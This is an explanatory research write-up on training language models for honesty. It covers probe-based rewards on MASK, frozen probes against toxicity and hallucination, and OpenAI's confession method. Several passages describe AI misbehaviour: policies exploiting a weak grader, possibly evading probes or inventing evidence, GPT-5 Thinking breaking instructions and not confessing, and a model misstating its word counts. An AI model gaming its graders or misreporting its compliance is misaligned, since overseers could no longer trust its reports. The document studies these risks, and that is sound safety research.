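For honesty, the team trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, and tested it on 100 questions from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it has stated elsewhere. The model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single updated probe at each of 16 layers, and to 0.75 with several probes per layer. Its answers stayed coherent. When told to write an article proving that *T. rex* never existed, the trained model objected that the dinosaur did exist. But the team chose which stage of training to report partly by the score on these same questions, which probably inflates the result. The main honesty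 results also cover only updated probes, so the evidence that a lie detector in particular needs updating is indirect.

This kind of updating is narrower than retraining a reward model on the policy's latest answers. For each update, the researchers ran the same labelled texts through the changed model, which corrects for shifts in the activations but adds no examples of new kinds of lies. After training, a fresh probe could still separate honest from dishonest answers of the kind it was fitted on, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. (AUROC is the chance that a random lie scores higher than a random honest answer.) On MASK, the AUROC was only 0.73 before training and about 0.7 afterwards.

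Freezing a probe does less harm when training can't adjust the policy's activations to fit the probe. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used a frozen probe to rank answers for DPO, and the share of toxic answers from a 1-billion-parameter model fell from 23% to 14%. New probes fitted after training still detected toxicity well. When they instead added the frozen probe's score to the loss while training on toxic comments, toxicity was 35%, compared with 38% without the probe. They ran each version once, and the two kinds of training had different purposes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

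### Frozen probes against hallucination

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026) trains probes on labels for factual truth, which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced by using web search to check claims in long answers written by Gemma-3-12B. One probe locates claims and another predicts which are false. When the second probe flags a claim, the policy must maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes, trained on Gemini's verdicts, score the retractions and corrections, and these scores form part of the reward.

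These reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the policy's text. Goodfire's own account, *Features as Rewards*, explains that the policy can raise its reward only by writing different words, since changing its own activations doesn't affect the copy. The policy could still learn to write bad corrections that the probes score as good.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but this includes detecting and correcting claims while the model writes, and choosing the best of 32 attempts each time. Without those additions, the trained policy hallucinated only 10% less than the original model. With the detection system but no training, the original model hallucinated about 31% less. The policy made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so the gain didn't come from saying less. Scoring the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800,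 compared with an estimated $344,000 using Gemini and web search.

The reward probes remained useful after 360 steps, and in a single run they worked as well on the trained policy's activations as on the original's. Using them to choose among 256 attempts gave a success rate nearly 15 points higher than asking Gemma to grade the attempts in words. However, Prasad and colleagues didn't compare them with updated probes, and they acknowledge that longer training might lead the policy to evade the probes. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final measurements, so any claims it consistently misjudges would distort both.

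### A separate reward for owning up

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which a model writes a "confession" after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the model should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. In one example, the model was asked to write sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words. It labelled its sentences with those counts without making sure they were right, then reported in its confession that it hadn't complied.

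OpenAI tested a version of GPT-5 Thinking on evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then didn't confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model complied. If the model broke its instructions 40% of the time, it would have left 11% of its violations unconfessed, compared with 44% if it broke them 10% of the time.

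Rewarding a model's confession separately from its answer can remove the incentive to hide a shortcut. Suppose that under a single reward, a hidden shortcut earns 1 point and an admitted one earns 0, so the model scores higher by hiding it. If the confession is rewarded separately, the answer keeps its point whatever the model confesses. An accurate admission then earns a second point, while a denial earns one only if the grader accepts it. If the grader accepts denials with probability q, a denial earns q points on average, so admitting is better whenever q is less than 1. The advantage is small if the grader is easy to fool, and it could disappear if developers began to use confessions to penalise answers, because admitting a shortcut would then lose the model points again.

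Grading a confession doesn't require knowing whether the model complied. OpenAI assumes that a true account backed by evidence is easier to produce than a convincing invention. A policy might still learn to invent evidence, or to confess to things it hadn't done if the grader favoured admissions. OpenAI tested the assumption by using a weak model to grade both the answers and the confessions. The policy learned to write answers that exploited the weak grader, and their true quality fell. Its confessions became more accurate, however, and by the end it admitted nearly all its violations. This is encouraging, but the experiments used relatively little computation, and longer training might produce false confessions that the grader accepts. Confessions also reveal bad behaviour without preventing it.

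### Honest answers that are false

According to OpenAI, most failed confessions came from a model that was confused or hadn't noticed its mistake. No reward for honesty can make a model report an error it hasn't detected. Likewise, a model can get a perfect score on MASK by sticking to a false belief under pressure. DolusChat avoids this problem only because the relevant facts are in the prompt.

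Probes trained on factual labels are meant to detect truth, but they can use only the information in the model's activations. Prasad and colleagues' detection system missed 44% of the trained policy's hallucinations. Some of these may be false beliefs that produce the same kind of activations as true ones.

Training for honesty could produce the strategic delusion that Evans and colleagues warned about, because a model could also raise its MASK score by coming to believe the falsehoods it tells. The probe-trained Qwen model kept its overall score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, which makes widespread damage unlikely. A more direct test would check the model's stated beliefs against an answer key before and after training.
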